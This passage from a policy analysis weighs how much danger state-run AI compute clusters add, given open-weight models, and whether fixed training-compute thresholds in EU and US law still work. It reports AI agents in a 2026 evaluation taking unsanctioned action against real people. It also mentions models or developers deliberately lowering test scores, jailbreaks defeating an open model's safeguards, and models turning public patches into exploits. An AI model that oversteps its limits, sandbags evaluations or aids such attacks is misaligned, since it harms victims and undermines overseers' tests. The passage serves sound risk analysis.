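On the earlier assumptions, JUPITER could match GPT-6 Astra between late 2027 and early 2029, and Alps between early 2028 and late 2029, but the frontier will have moved on by then. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that models can complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models beat that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a cluster 11 to 16 months behind the frontier, as Alps was in September 2026, could train models that complete tasks only a fifth to an eleventh as long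 as the leading models can. That would be a serious handicap against a defender who uses the newest models, but would matter much less against an organisation whose network is no better protected than Zero Energy.

There is much less evidence about biological danger. Researchers can't safely test whether a model helps people make a pathogen by letting them make one, so they measure parts of the problem. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than American models do, but this doesn't show how useful its answers would be. In October 2026, AISI published tests of whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biological tools from limited published information. If they can, a state could obtain such tools without a large cluster or the original developer's permission. Cyber results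 are a poor guide to biological danger because a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill.

### What a state can already download

Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The lag was four months on Epoch AI's general index in May 2026, and eight to ten months on the private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured a lag of six to seven months in hacking, where the best open model was Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3.

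Government tests give similar figures, but they don't all find that open models are further behind in cyber than in general. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cyber lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI compared GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 performed similarly to a model from February 2026 in cyber and to one from December 2025 overall, so it was further behind overall than in cyber.

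The gap in practical work may be larger than any of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that open developers concentrate more on benchmark scores, while the large closed companies learn more from paying customers. The figures may also overstate the gap, because outside companies sometimes run open models with subtle faults that make the models look worse than they are. All these figures are for gaps that open models have already closed, so they can't show how long today's best closed models will stay ahead.

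The table compares downloading a model with training one. The cluster figures use the earlier lag formula, assuming that frontier compute grows fourfold a year, that GPT-6 Astra is the frontier in September 2026, and that g ranges from 10 to 3. They don't include the 90 days of training.

| Source of the model | Age of the newest frontier model it matches |
|---|---|
| Download, general index | 4 months |
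| Download, cyber | 6–7 months |
| Download, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Horinger, if China used the whole site | 5–7 months |
| JUPITER | 9–13 months |
| Alps | 11–16 months |
| Abu Dhabi | 12–17 months |
| Helios | 21–32 months |

The owners of the four national clusters already running can usually get a better open model for free than they could train themselves. If open models stay six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber abilities, one with the abilities of GPT-6 Astra will appear in spring 2027. Other states and criminals would then have those abilities about one to two and a half years before Alps could train such a model.

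But the formula may underestimate what a very skilled laboratory can do. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of what Alps could perform in 90 days. The formula would put a run of that size 14 to 21 months behind the frontier, but Kimi K2.5 scored between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, and those models were then nine and six months old. A team as good as Moonshot's, with sole use of Alps, could probably train a better model than the free ones. Few state laboratories have such a team, but a government that can direct a leading company may not need one.

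A national cluster can also add danger without training anything, because its owner can run many copies of a downloaded model. At 16 chips per copy, enough for the largest open-weight models, Alps could hold about 670 copies at once. A criminal with the same model could afford to run far fewer. This danger grows whenever someone publishes a better model, even if the owner never benefits from the fall in compute needed for training.

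### When downloading is not enough

Open releases may not continue. Meta published the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, but Epoch AI lists Meta's newer model, Muse Spark, as available only through an online service. Alibaba also released Qwen3-Max only through an online service. But neither company can recall the models it has already published, so even if open releases stopped, states would still have capable models to build on.

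The best of those models may be Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters became public in November 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it does about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a leading closed model of June 2026. If Mythos 5 took as much compute as the fourfold trend implies for its date, Alps could match it between autumn 2027 and spring 2029. The later date is more likely if open releases stop, because the cluster's owner would have fewer new models to learn from. For the next year or two, a halt in open releases would therefore hardly change what training on Alps adds, but after that, training would become the state's main way to get a better model.

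Developers can also keep publishing models but leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That doubled its failure rate, but the model still scored far above its predecessor's 33%. AISI still found it comparable to Mythos 5, which suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from general skill in programming and reasoning. A developer can't remove that skill without ruining the product.

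Data removal may work better in biology, where dangerous knowledge is more specialised. AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and left other abilities largely intact, but that the protection might not survive further training. A state with a cluster and its own biological data could do that training, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. The reference cluster can perform 10^23 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit on further training, in about seven hours. Data removal therefore gives a state a reason to own some chips, but not necessarily a large cluster.

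The same is true of data that only the state has, such as an intelligence agency's records of unpublished software flaws. The agency could train a downloaded model further on those records. Most of the extra danger would then come from the records.

Secrecy is seldom a reason to train from scratch, because a state can run a downloaded model on its own chips without the developer seeing how it is used. Distrust is a better reason, since a foreign developer could have hidden a flaw in the model. AISI's work with Anthropic suggests that corrupting training data may be easier than researchers used to think. But a model that a state trains in secret adds a danger even if it is no better than the free ones, because nobody outside the state can test it and warn potential victims about what it can do, as AISI and CAISI can with Kimi or GLM.

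### Whether defenders use the interval

Defenders had about four months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Zhipu AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos, can build complete cyberattacks by itself. In the researchers' tests, simple techniques defeated its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, but Barry's independent ranking puts GLM-5.3 first among open models in cyber capabilities.

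Software makers used some of that time to improve security. Project Glasswing found software flaws, and *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer. By late September there had been no comparable rise in attacks.

By November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC blamed widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It did not single out GLM-5.3, so the timing may be a coincidence.

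The attackers were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. The NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect. A longer interval might therefore do little for organisations that had left known weaknesses open for years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* says that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed, and predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, which is before the later dates on which Alps or JUPITER could match GPT-6 Astra.

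Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders for now. Attackers' software can detect whether an attack has worked, but defenders often have no such signal. An automated repair can also shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve it. The NCSC is developing AI systems to find and fix weaknesses in government networks, but Chismon warns organisations not to wait for them.

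Publishing a security fix can help a weaker attacker. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 was given fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model identified the flaws and built attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A state with an older model can therefore exploit some flaws that only the newest models could find, if it acts before users receive the update. Software makers can shorten that period by delivering fixes as soon as they publish them.

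Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted there replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

On balance, the evidence suggests that well-run organisations become harder targets within months, while neglected ones may stay vulnerable for years. A past frontier model would therefore keep much of its value for an attacker who doesn't care which hospital or factory it hits, but less for one who wants to break into a particular, well-defended ministry.

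Defences adopted later can't prevent some harms. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in internet cryptography may lead to one such harm. Both companies plan to finish switching to safer standards before Alps is likely to match GPT-6 Astra. But if the weaknesses allow someone to decrypt stored messages, which neither company has said, a state could record encrypted traffic now and read it once its own model had found the same method.

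### Hostile states, theft and accidents

The danger from a state's own use of a model depends largely on what the state already wants. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but not to change their goals. Training a better model on Alps would not give Switzerland a reason to attack anyone. A government that already attacks other countries' networks could do so more often and with fewer people. Some such governments are already using AI tools without waiting to train their own models. The FBI has warned that state-sponsored groups, as well as criminals, are using Artex, the most prominent of the new hacking tools.

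A government that can run a national cluster gains little from a model that gives amateurs basic expertise, because it can usually hire programmers and biologists. A terrorist group that stole the model could gain much more. National clusters may be easier to steal from than a leading company's clusters, since hundreds of researchers from several institutions may share one. But theft adds danger only if the stolen model is better than freely available models or contains knowledge they lack. A state could do as much harm without hostile intent by publishing a model more dangerous than those already available.

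A state's model could also cause harm by accident. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents that AISI was evaluating took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. If a government institute that specialises in such tests can lose control of AI agents, a less experienced state laboratory could too. It would run much the same risk with a downloaded model of equal ability. Training its own model adds a further risk, because a new model may have faults that nobody has seen, whereas thousands of people have already used the popular open models. These risks matter most to people who, like MIRI, worry mainly about loss of control.

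### When the added danger is large, small or nil

A state adds practically no danger by training its own model when an open model is at least as capable, the state can adapt that open model to the same purposes, and its own model isn't capable enough to cause a serious accident. Most national clusters are in this position today. Helios could train only models roughly two years behind the frontier, and Apertus took about as much compute as Kimi K2.5 but is far less capable.

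A state's model adds little danger if it is only somewhat better than the free ones, or if it is secret but likely targets have had time to prepare. A skilled team with full use of the Alps or JUPITER supercomputer might be able to train such a model within a few years. It could still help a hostile state attack poorly defended organisations, but so could the open models that criminals already use.

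The added danger is large only if several conditions hold at once. The model must be clearly better than anything the state could download, which requires either a cluster close to the frontier in size or an end to open releases. Horinger could already be large enough if the Chinese government took it over, and HUMAIN's planned chips in Saudi Arabia might be if they all worked together. The state must also be hostile, careless or unable to protect the model, and the harm must be one that defenders can't prevent in the time they have. Biological weapons are the most worrying possibility, though the evidence that AI models would help a state make them is still weak.

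A treaty like MIRI's would make some of these conditions more likely. It would stop companies from training and publishing better models, so a government with a hidden cluster could no longer get the same abilities by downloading a model. Defenders would also have no newer models to prepare with. Training efficiency would probably improve more slowly than it does now, but any model the hidden cluster trained that was more capable than the last open release would be new to everyone else.

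## What a compute threshold does when it never changes

The compute thresholds already in law are much milder than MIRI's proposed cap. Developers in Europe and the United States may train models of any size, but once a run passes a threshold they have to report it, test the model or publish safety plans. The two thresholds in use, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, date from 2023, when the largest runs were far smaller and training methods less efficient.

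### The numbers in law

The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text of the rule as of 27 July 2026, still sets the EU's compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a model above the threshold is among the most advanced, and its provider has extra duties, including notifying the Commission within two weeks, evaluating the model and guarding it against theft.

According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a provider can ask the Commission to exempt a model that is above the compute threshold but isn't among the most advanced. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models. It can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher,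 according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish reports on their models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased models and control their own use of them, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* and an analysis by the California Legislature. New York's RAISE Act will apply the same compute and revenue tests from 1 January 2027, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

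Both states took the figure of 10^26 from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also required anyone with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second at a single site to report the cluster's location and computing power.

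| Rule | Line | Status in December 2026 | Time for the reference cluster to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force | 29 days |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force | 289 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Starts 1 January 2027 | 289 days |
| US order, general models | 10^26 operations | Revoked | 289 days |
| US order, biological models | 10^23 operations | Revoked | 7 hours |
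| US order, clusters | 10^20 operations per second | Revoked | Never (peak speed is a tenth of the line) |

### State-run projects

These rules reach few state-run projects. The AI Act can apply to a government, because the European Commission's *Article 3* defines providers to include public authorities and agencies. But the duties for general-purpose models begin only when the provider places a model on the EU market. *Article 2 Scope*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also excludes research before a model's release, models made solely for science, and AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

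Switzerland's Apertus is within the Act's scope because anyone in the EU can download it, but its training compute of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold. If Swiss researchers trained a model with ten times as much compute and gave it only to the Swiss army, they would have no obligations to the Commission.

The American state laws have even less effect on governments. A public laboratory is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue, and SB 53 exempts lawful activity of the federal government. California is planning its own public cluster, CalCompute, and a consortium must deliver a design by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. If CalCompute were as large as the reference cluster, a 90-day run on it would use less than a third of the compute that triggers California's law.

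### More capable models below the line

Each year, a new training run just under a fixed threshold has g times the effective compute of one the year before. At g = 3, a run of 10^25 FLOP matches a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP from a year earlier. After four years, a run of 10^25 FLOP matches one of 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP from the start of the period. The four-year equivalent would be 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at g = 2 and 10^29 FLOP at g = 10.

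The EU agreed on its threshold in December 2023, three years ago. The largest model that year was Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If training efficiency has since tripled every year, a developer could now match Gemini Ultra with 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold. The reference cluster would finish that training run in just over five days.

This has already happened with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the law does not presume that it is among the most advanced models. GPT-4, a much weaker model, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and is over the threshold. The Commission counts some computation that Epoch AI may have left out, such as generating synthetic data, but the total would have to be over 70% higher for Kimi K2.5 to reach the threshold.

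### More models above the line

Meanwhile, more developers can afford to train models above the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that a training run at the 10^25 FLOP threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were developing such models. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek reported, a run of that size on H100-class chips costs about $14 million.

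In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed each compute threshold. They assumed that total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would spend 30–40% of it on training models for release. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023, when roughly 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The ranges are 90% intervals.

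| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The number of models that cross 10^25 FLOP each year also grows, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028 in the central forecast. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, the real counts all fell within its intervals, but they had based the method on data from those same years.

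Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and got similar results. It forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment levels off and rises to 528 if it booms. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both forecasts use the same database of notable models.

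The forecasts are hard to check against current numbers because nobody seems to have published a full count for late 2026. Epoch AI has listed 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the newest from mid-2025, and another 22 that might have been. The count of 33 is almost exactly halfway between Kumar and Manning's central figures for the ends of 2024 and 2025, so the forecast was on track at that point. One of the 33 models, Metabrain, belongs to Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state-controlled oil company.

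Only 9 of the 33 estimates are high-precision. Epoch AI inferred many of the others from benchmark scores or from what it knew about a company's hardware. A regulator can ask the developer for the real figure, but it first has to suspect that a model exceeds the threshold.

The Commission could have fewer models to supervise than these forecasts suggest, because some models are never offered in Europe and it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose. The number could also be higher, because companies that substantially modify someone else's model may take on duties too. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the central forecasts are right and every model is in scope, each member of staff would supervise about two models at the end of 2026 and between four and five by the end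 of 2028.

### Whether the number should rise or fall

The two trends call for opposite corrections, so whether a fixed number has become too low or too high depends on its purpose.

If legislators want to supervise whoever is building the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as training runs grow. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was a fifth of the largest training run in December 2023. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, so keeping the same ratio would now require a threshold of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twenty times higher. If legislators instead want to control a particular capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as less compute is needed to reach it. Assuming a model needed 10^25 FLOP to have that capability in 2023, the threshold at g = 3 would now have to be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, 27 times lower.

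After three years, the right threshold for singling out frontier training runs is about 540 times the right threshold for catching models of a fixed capability. A 90-day run on the reference cluster would use about a sixth of the compute allowed under the higher threshold, but would cross the lower one in 26 hours. If the compute used in frontier runs keeps growing fourfold a year and training efficiency threefold, the ratio between the two thresholds will grow 12-fold each year.

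The AI Act's compute threshold is mainly meant to identify frontier models. The Act compares models with the most advanced ones, and the Commission says it may update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models". If that is the threshold's purpose, 10^25 FLOP is now much too low. A treaty that bans models above a fixed level of danger has to lower its compute cap over time, because reaching that level takes less and less compute.

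A fixed compute threshold would stay right only if it were meant to hold risk constant, rather than capability, and defences improved exactly as fast as training efficiency. If defences improved more slowly than that, the threshold would have to fall, but not as fast as one meant to hold capability constant. Defences and training efficiency have no reason to improve at the same rate, and defences against cyberattacks and against pathogens improve at very different speeds.

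### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the most detailed defence of compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a crude measure of danger and would use it only to decide which models to examine further. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model. The results would determine which safeguards the model needed, and the developer could drop the precautions if it proved harmless.

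Like MIRI, they value compute because developers can estimate it before training begins. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the developer's methods. It also tracks cost, so the rules affect companies that can afford to comply. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

Heim and Koessler note that as models of a given ability need less compute, regulators have a reason to lower the threshold, but a lower threshold would burden start-ups and universities. They argue that the threshold might need to fall at most as fast as efficiency improves, and possibly more slowly, because societies may adapt and regulators may learn that some models are safer than they feared.

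They also sort possible thresholds by their distance from the frontier. In mid-2024, a threshold of 10^26 applied only to models larger than any then known, while one of 10^25 applied to models at the frontier. They considered 10^24 very cautious and the most likely to include harmless models. The largest run is now near 10^27, so the American states' threshold of 10^26 is where the EU's threshold of 10^25 was in 2024. The EU's threshold is now in the very cautious category, though no one decided to put it there.

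They advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Developers have since greatly expanded post-training, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, so the EU's decision to count both stages now looks like the better choice.

Dean Ball made the best-known case against compute thresholds in autumn 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. Ball thinks a threshold is acceptable as a temporary way to get the four largest companies to talk to the government, but not for imposing lasting or costly duties. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. If legislators raise it to spare those companies, it misses small models that have caught up with older large ones. Ball notes that models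 with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on important benchmarks within 18 months.

Ball adds that new technology can undermine a threshold in two ways. Models such as OpenAI's o1 improve by reasoning for longer, which training compute doesn't measure, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would probably not have covered o1's first versions. Developers may also learn to split a training run among several data centres. If a rule made data centres identify customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, evaders would then know exactly how small to make each part.

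Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without a threshold, regulators would have to test every new model, and thousands of evaluations would hurt start-ups most. Other filters, such as the number of users, are less closely related to a model's abilities and often can't be measured until after release. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it. Legislators could cover reasoning models by counting more kinds of compute, or by including any model that performs as well as those above the threshold.

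This reply works well for companies but is weaker for governments, which can keep a project secret for years and have no regulator to fear. It also doesn't resolve Ball's dilemma, because it deliberately leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall in the long run. It therefore justifies using a compute threshold as a filter, but doesn't justify keeping that threshold fixed.

Even a well-maintained filter can miss a leading model. The article suggests a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people then expected GPT-5 to use, so 10^26 FLOP would have seemed reasonable. But GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates used roughly 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is about right, GPT-5 would have stayed below the threshold.

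### Scheduled revision

The simplest remedy is to change the number regularly. The AI Act already requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", which it can do without a new law. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators review the threshold every couple of months. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, has published six reports by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models, including one on compute thresholds. Legislators amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but the threshold is still 10^25.

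California made its compute threshold harder to revise. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers. In the final version, the state's technology department only sends the Legislature recommendations each year, so changing the threshold requires another law.

Revision depends on officials acting in time and knowing whether to raise or lower the threshold. The AI Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it, but doesn't specify the direction for either. Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware is a misunderstanding, since cheaper chips make a 10^25 FLOP training run more common but no more dangerous.

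For the reference cluster, whether the Commission raises or lowers the threshold matters more than when it does so. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, a 90-day run would fall below it, even though the cluster's models would keep improving. If it lowered the threshold ninefold every two years, to keep up with g = 3, the cluster would need about three days of training to reach it after the first revision and nine hours after the second. Just before each revision, a run at the threshold would achieve what had taken nine times as much compute two years earlier.

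Legislators could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, so that it rises automatically. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, though the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a stable count.

The weakness of this design is that it depends entirely on one number that companies rarely publish. An unusually large run, like Grok-3's, would raise the threshold for everyone and could immediately release several capable models from supervision. The rule would not cover the reference cluster even at the start, because a tenth of Astra's compute is three times that of the cluster's 90-day run. If frontier runs grew fourfold a year, the threshold would be about fifty times the cluster's run after two years.

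### Thresholds adjusted for efficiency

Regulators could lower a threshold meant to control a fixed capability by dividing it by g each year, but nobody knows g well enough to set that schedule. The table starts from a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and shows where it would be four years later. The times assume 40% utilisation.

| Assumed g | Line after four years | Time to reach it on the reference cluster | Time to reach it on 16 chips |
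|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 43 hours | 3.1 years |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 hours | 7 months |
| 10 | 10^21 FLOP | 4 minutes | 2 days |

The reference cluster would cross the line easily in every case, so the uncertainty hardly matters for a national cluster of that size, but it matters a great deal for smaller groups. At g = 2, a group with 16 chips could practically ignore the rule, while at g = 10 it would have to report almost anything it trained. Even the middle line would apply to many models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025.

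Regulators could set the threshold in effective compute and measure how efficient each model is instead of guessing a rate. Heim and Koessler advise against this for now. Someone would have to choose the benchmark, the prompts and the stage at which to test the model. A developer could deliberately make the model do badly, and the result would not be known until after training. They think companies can use effective compute internally, and that with better standards it might one day serve as a kind of GDP per capita for AI.

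This remedy also has trouble with gains that depend on scale. If regulators calculated a single g from the largest training runs, they would lower the threshold too quickly for a cluster that never grows.

### Capability tests

Testing what a model can do doesn't require counting its training compute, so a test can still find a dangerous ability if the compute needed to produce it falls to a hundredth of what it was. Heim and Koessler agree that capabilities are more closely tied to risk than compute is, and want regulators to use a compute threshold as a first filter and then test the models that exceed it.

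Tests have serious faults as a replacement for the filter. Small changes to a prompt can change the result, and failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. Developers can choose flattering tests, and either they or the model might deliberately lower the scores. Regulators need skilled staff and access to the model, and the Commission's unit, with 36 people, could hardly test every model released in Europe.

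For the reference cluster, the main problem is timing, because outside testers can examine a model only after the state has trained it, and not at all if the state keeps it secret. With a compute threshold, an inspector who knows the chip count can at least work out in advance how large a model the cluster could train.

Tests are more useful for correcting a threshold's mistakes. The Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as risky and exempt a weak one above it. If it used both powers actively, it would bring Kimi K2.5 under the rules and release models like GPT-4 from them. But it would have to examine models one at a time, which a fixed threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

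### Limits on cluster size

A rule can apply to hardware instead of training runs. The revoked American order had thresholds for both clusters and models, and the two roughly matched. A cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second would need 29 days, at 40% utilisation, to perform 10^26 operations. Clusters are easier to see than training runs, and a state that has to declare its hardware can't avoid the rule by keeping its models secret.

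But a cluster limit doesn't account for how long the owner trains. The reference cluster and Alps have a tenth of the speed at which the order applied, and JUPITER's speed is within a factor of about two of theirs. In a full year of training, the reference cluster could perform 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which would exceed the order's threshold for models even though the cluster is far below the threshold for clusters.

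Efficiency gains also weaken a hardware limit. After 2.1 years at g = 3, the reference cluster could train what a cluster ten times larger can train today. To keep a fixed capability out of reach, the limit would have to fall as fast as a limit on training runs. A limit written as a number of chips would also go out of date quickly as chips get faster. Reaching 10^20 operations per second took about 100,000 H100s, but takes only about 44,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwells.

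Owners could also avoid the threshold by splitting their chips between sites. The American order counted only machines in the same data centre, so it would not have covered two linked sites that were each just under the threshold. Ball thinks that training across many scattered sites is technically difficult and that its limits are unknown, but points out that nearly every developer has a reason to make it work.

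### Duties attached to developers

Finally, legislators can regulate companies by size rather than by the compute used to train each model. New York moved in this direction before its law took effect. The original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final version drops the cost test and reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

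A revenue test tracks the leading companies without requiring a forecast of g. It also covers a large company that makes a highly efficient model, provided the company has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. But because the test measures commercial success, a well-funded start-up with few customers can train a frontier model and escape the heaviest duties, as can a government laboratory, which may have no customers.

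A test based on spending would work better for states in principle, but the amounts involved are too small to trigger it. At $2 per chip-hour, a 90-day run on the whole reference cluster is worth $43 million, less than half of the $100 million in the original New York bill. Ball notes that a dollar limit automatically corresponds to more compute as computing gets cheaper. With chips improving 49% a year for the same price and g at 3, $100 million would buy about 4.5 times as much effective compute each year as the year before. A dollar limit would therefore control a fixed capability less well than an unchanged compute threshold. It would also lag behind as a filter for the frontier, because the leaders' raw compute is growing about fourfold a year, while the raw compute that $100 million buys is growing only 1.5-fold.

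Legislators could avoid both tests by specifying which developers a law covers, including public ones. The law might require any laboratory that uses a state-funded cluster of 10,000 chips or more to report every large training run, whatever it costs and whether anyone releases the model or not. It would then cover the reference cluster for as long as the cluster operated, however efficient training became. But a government can exempt its own military and intelligence agencies, as the EU's members insisted on doing in the AI Act, and domestic laws don't bind foreign states.
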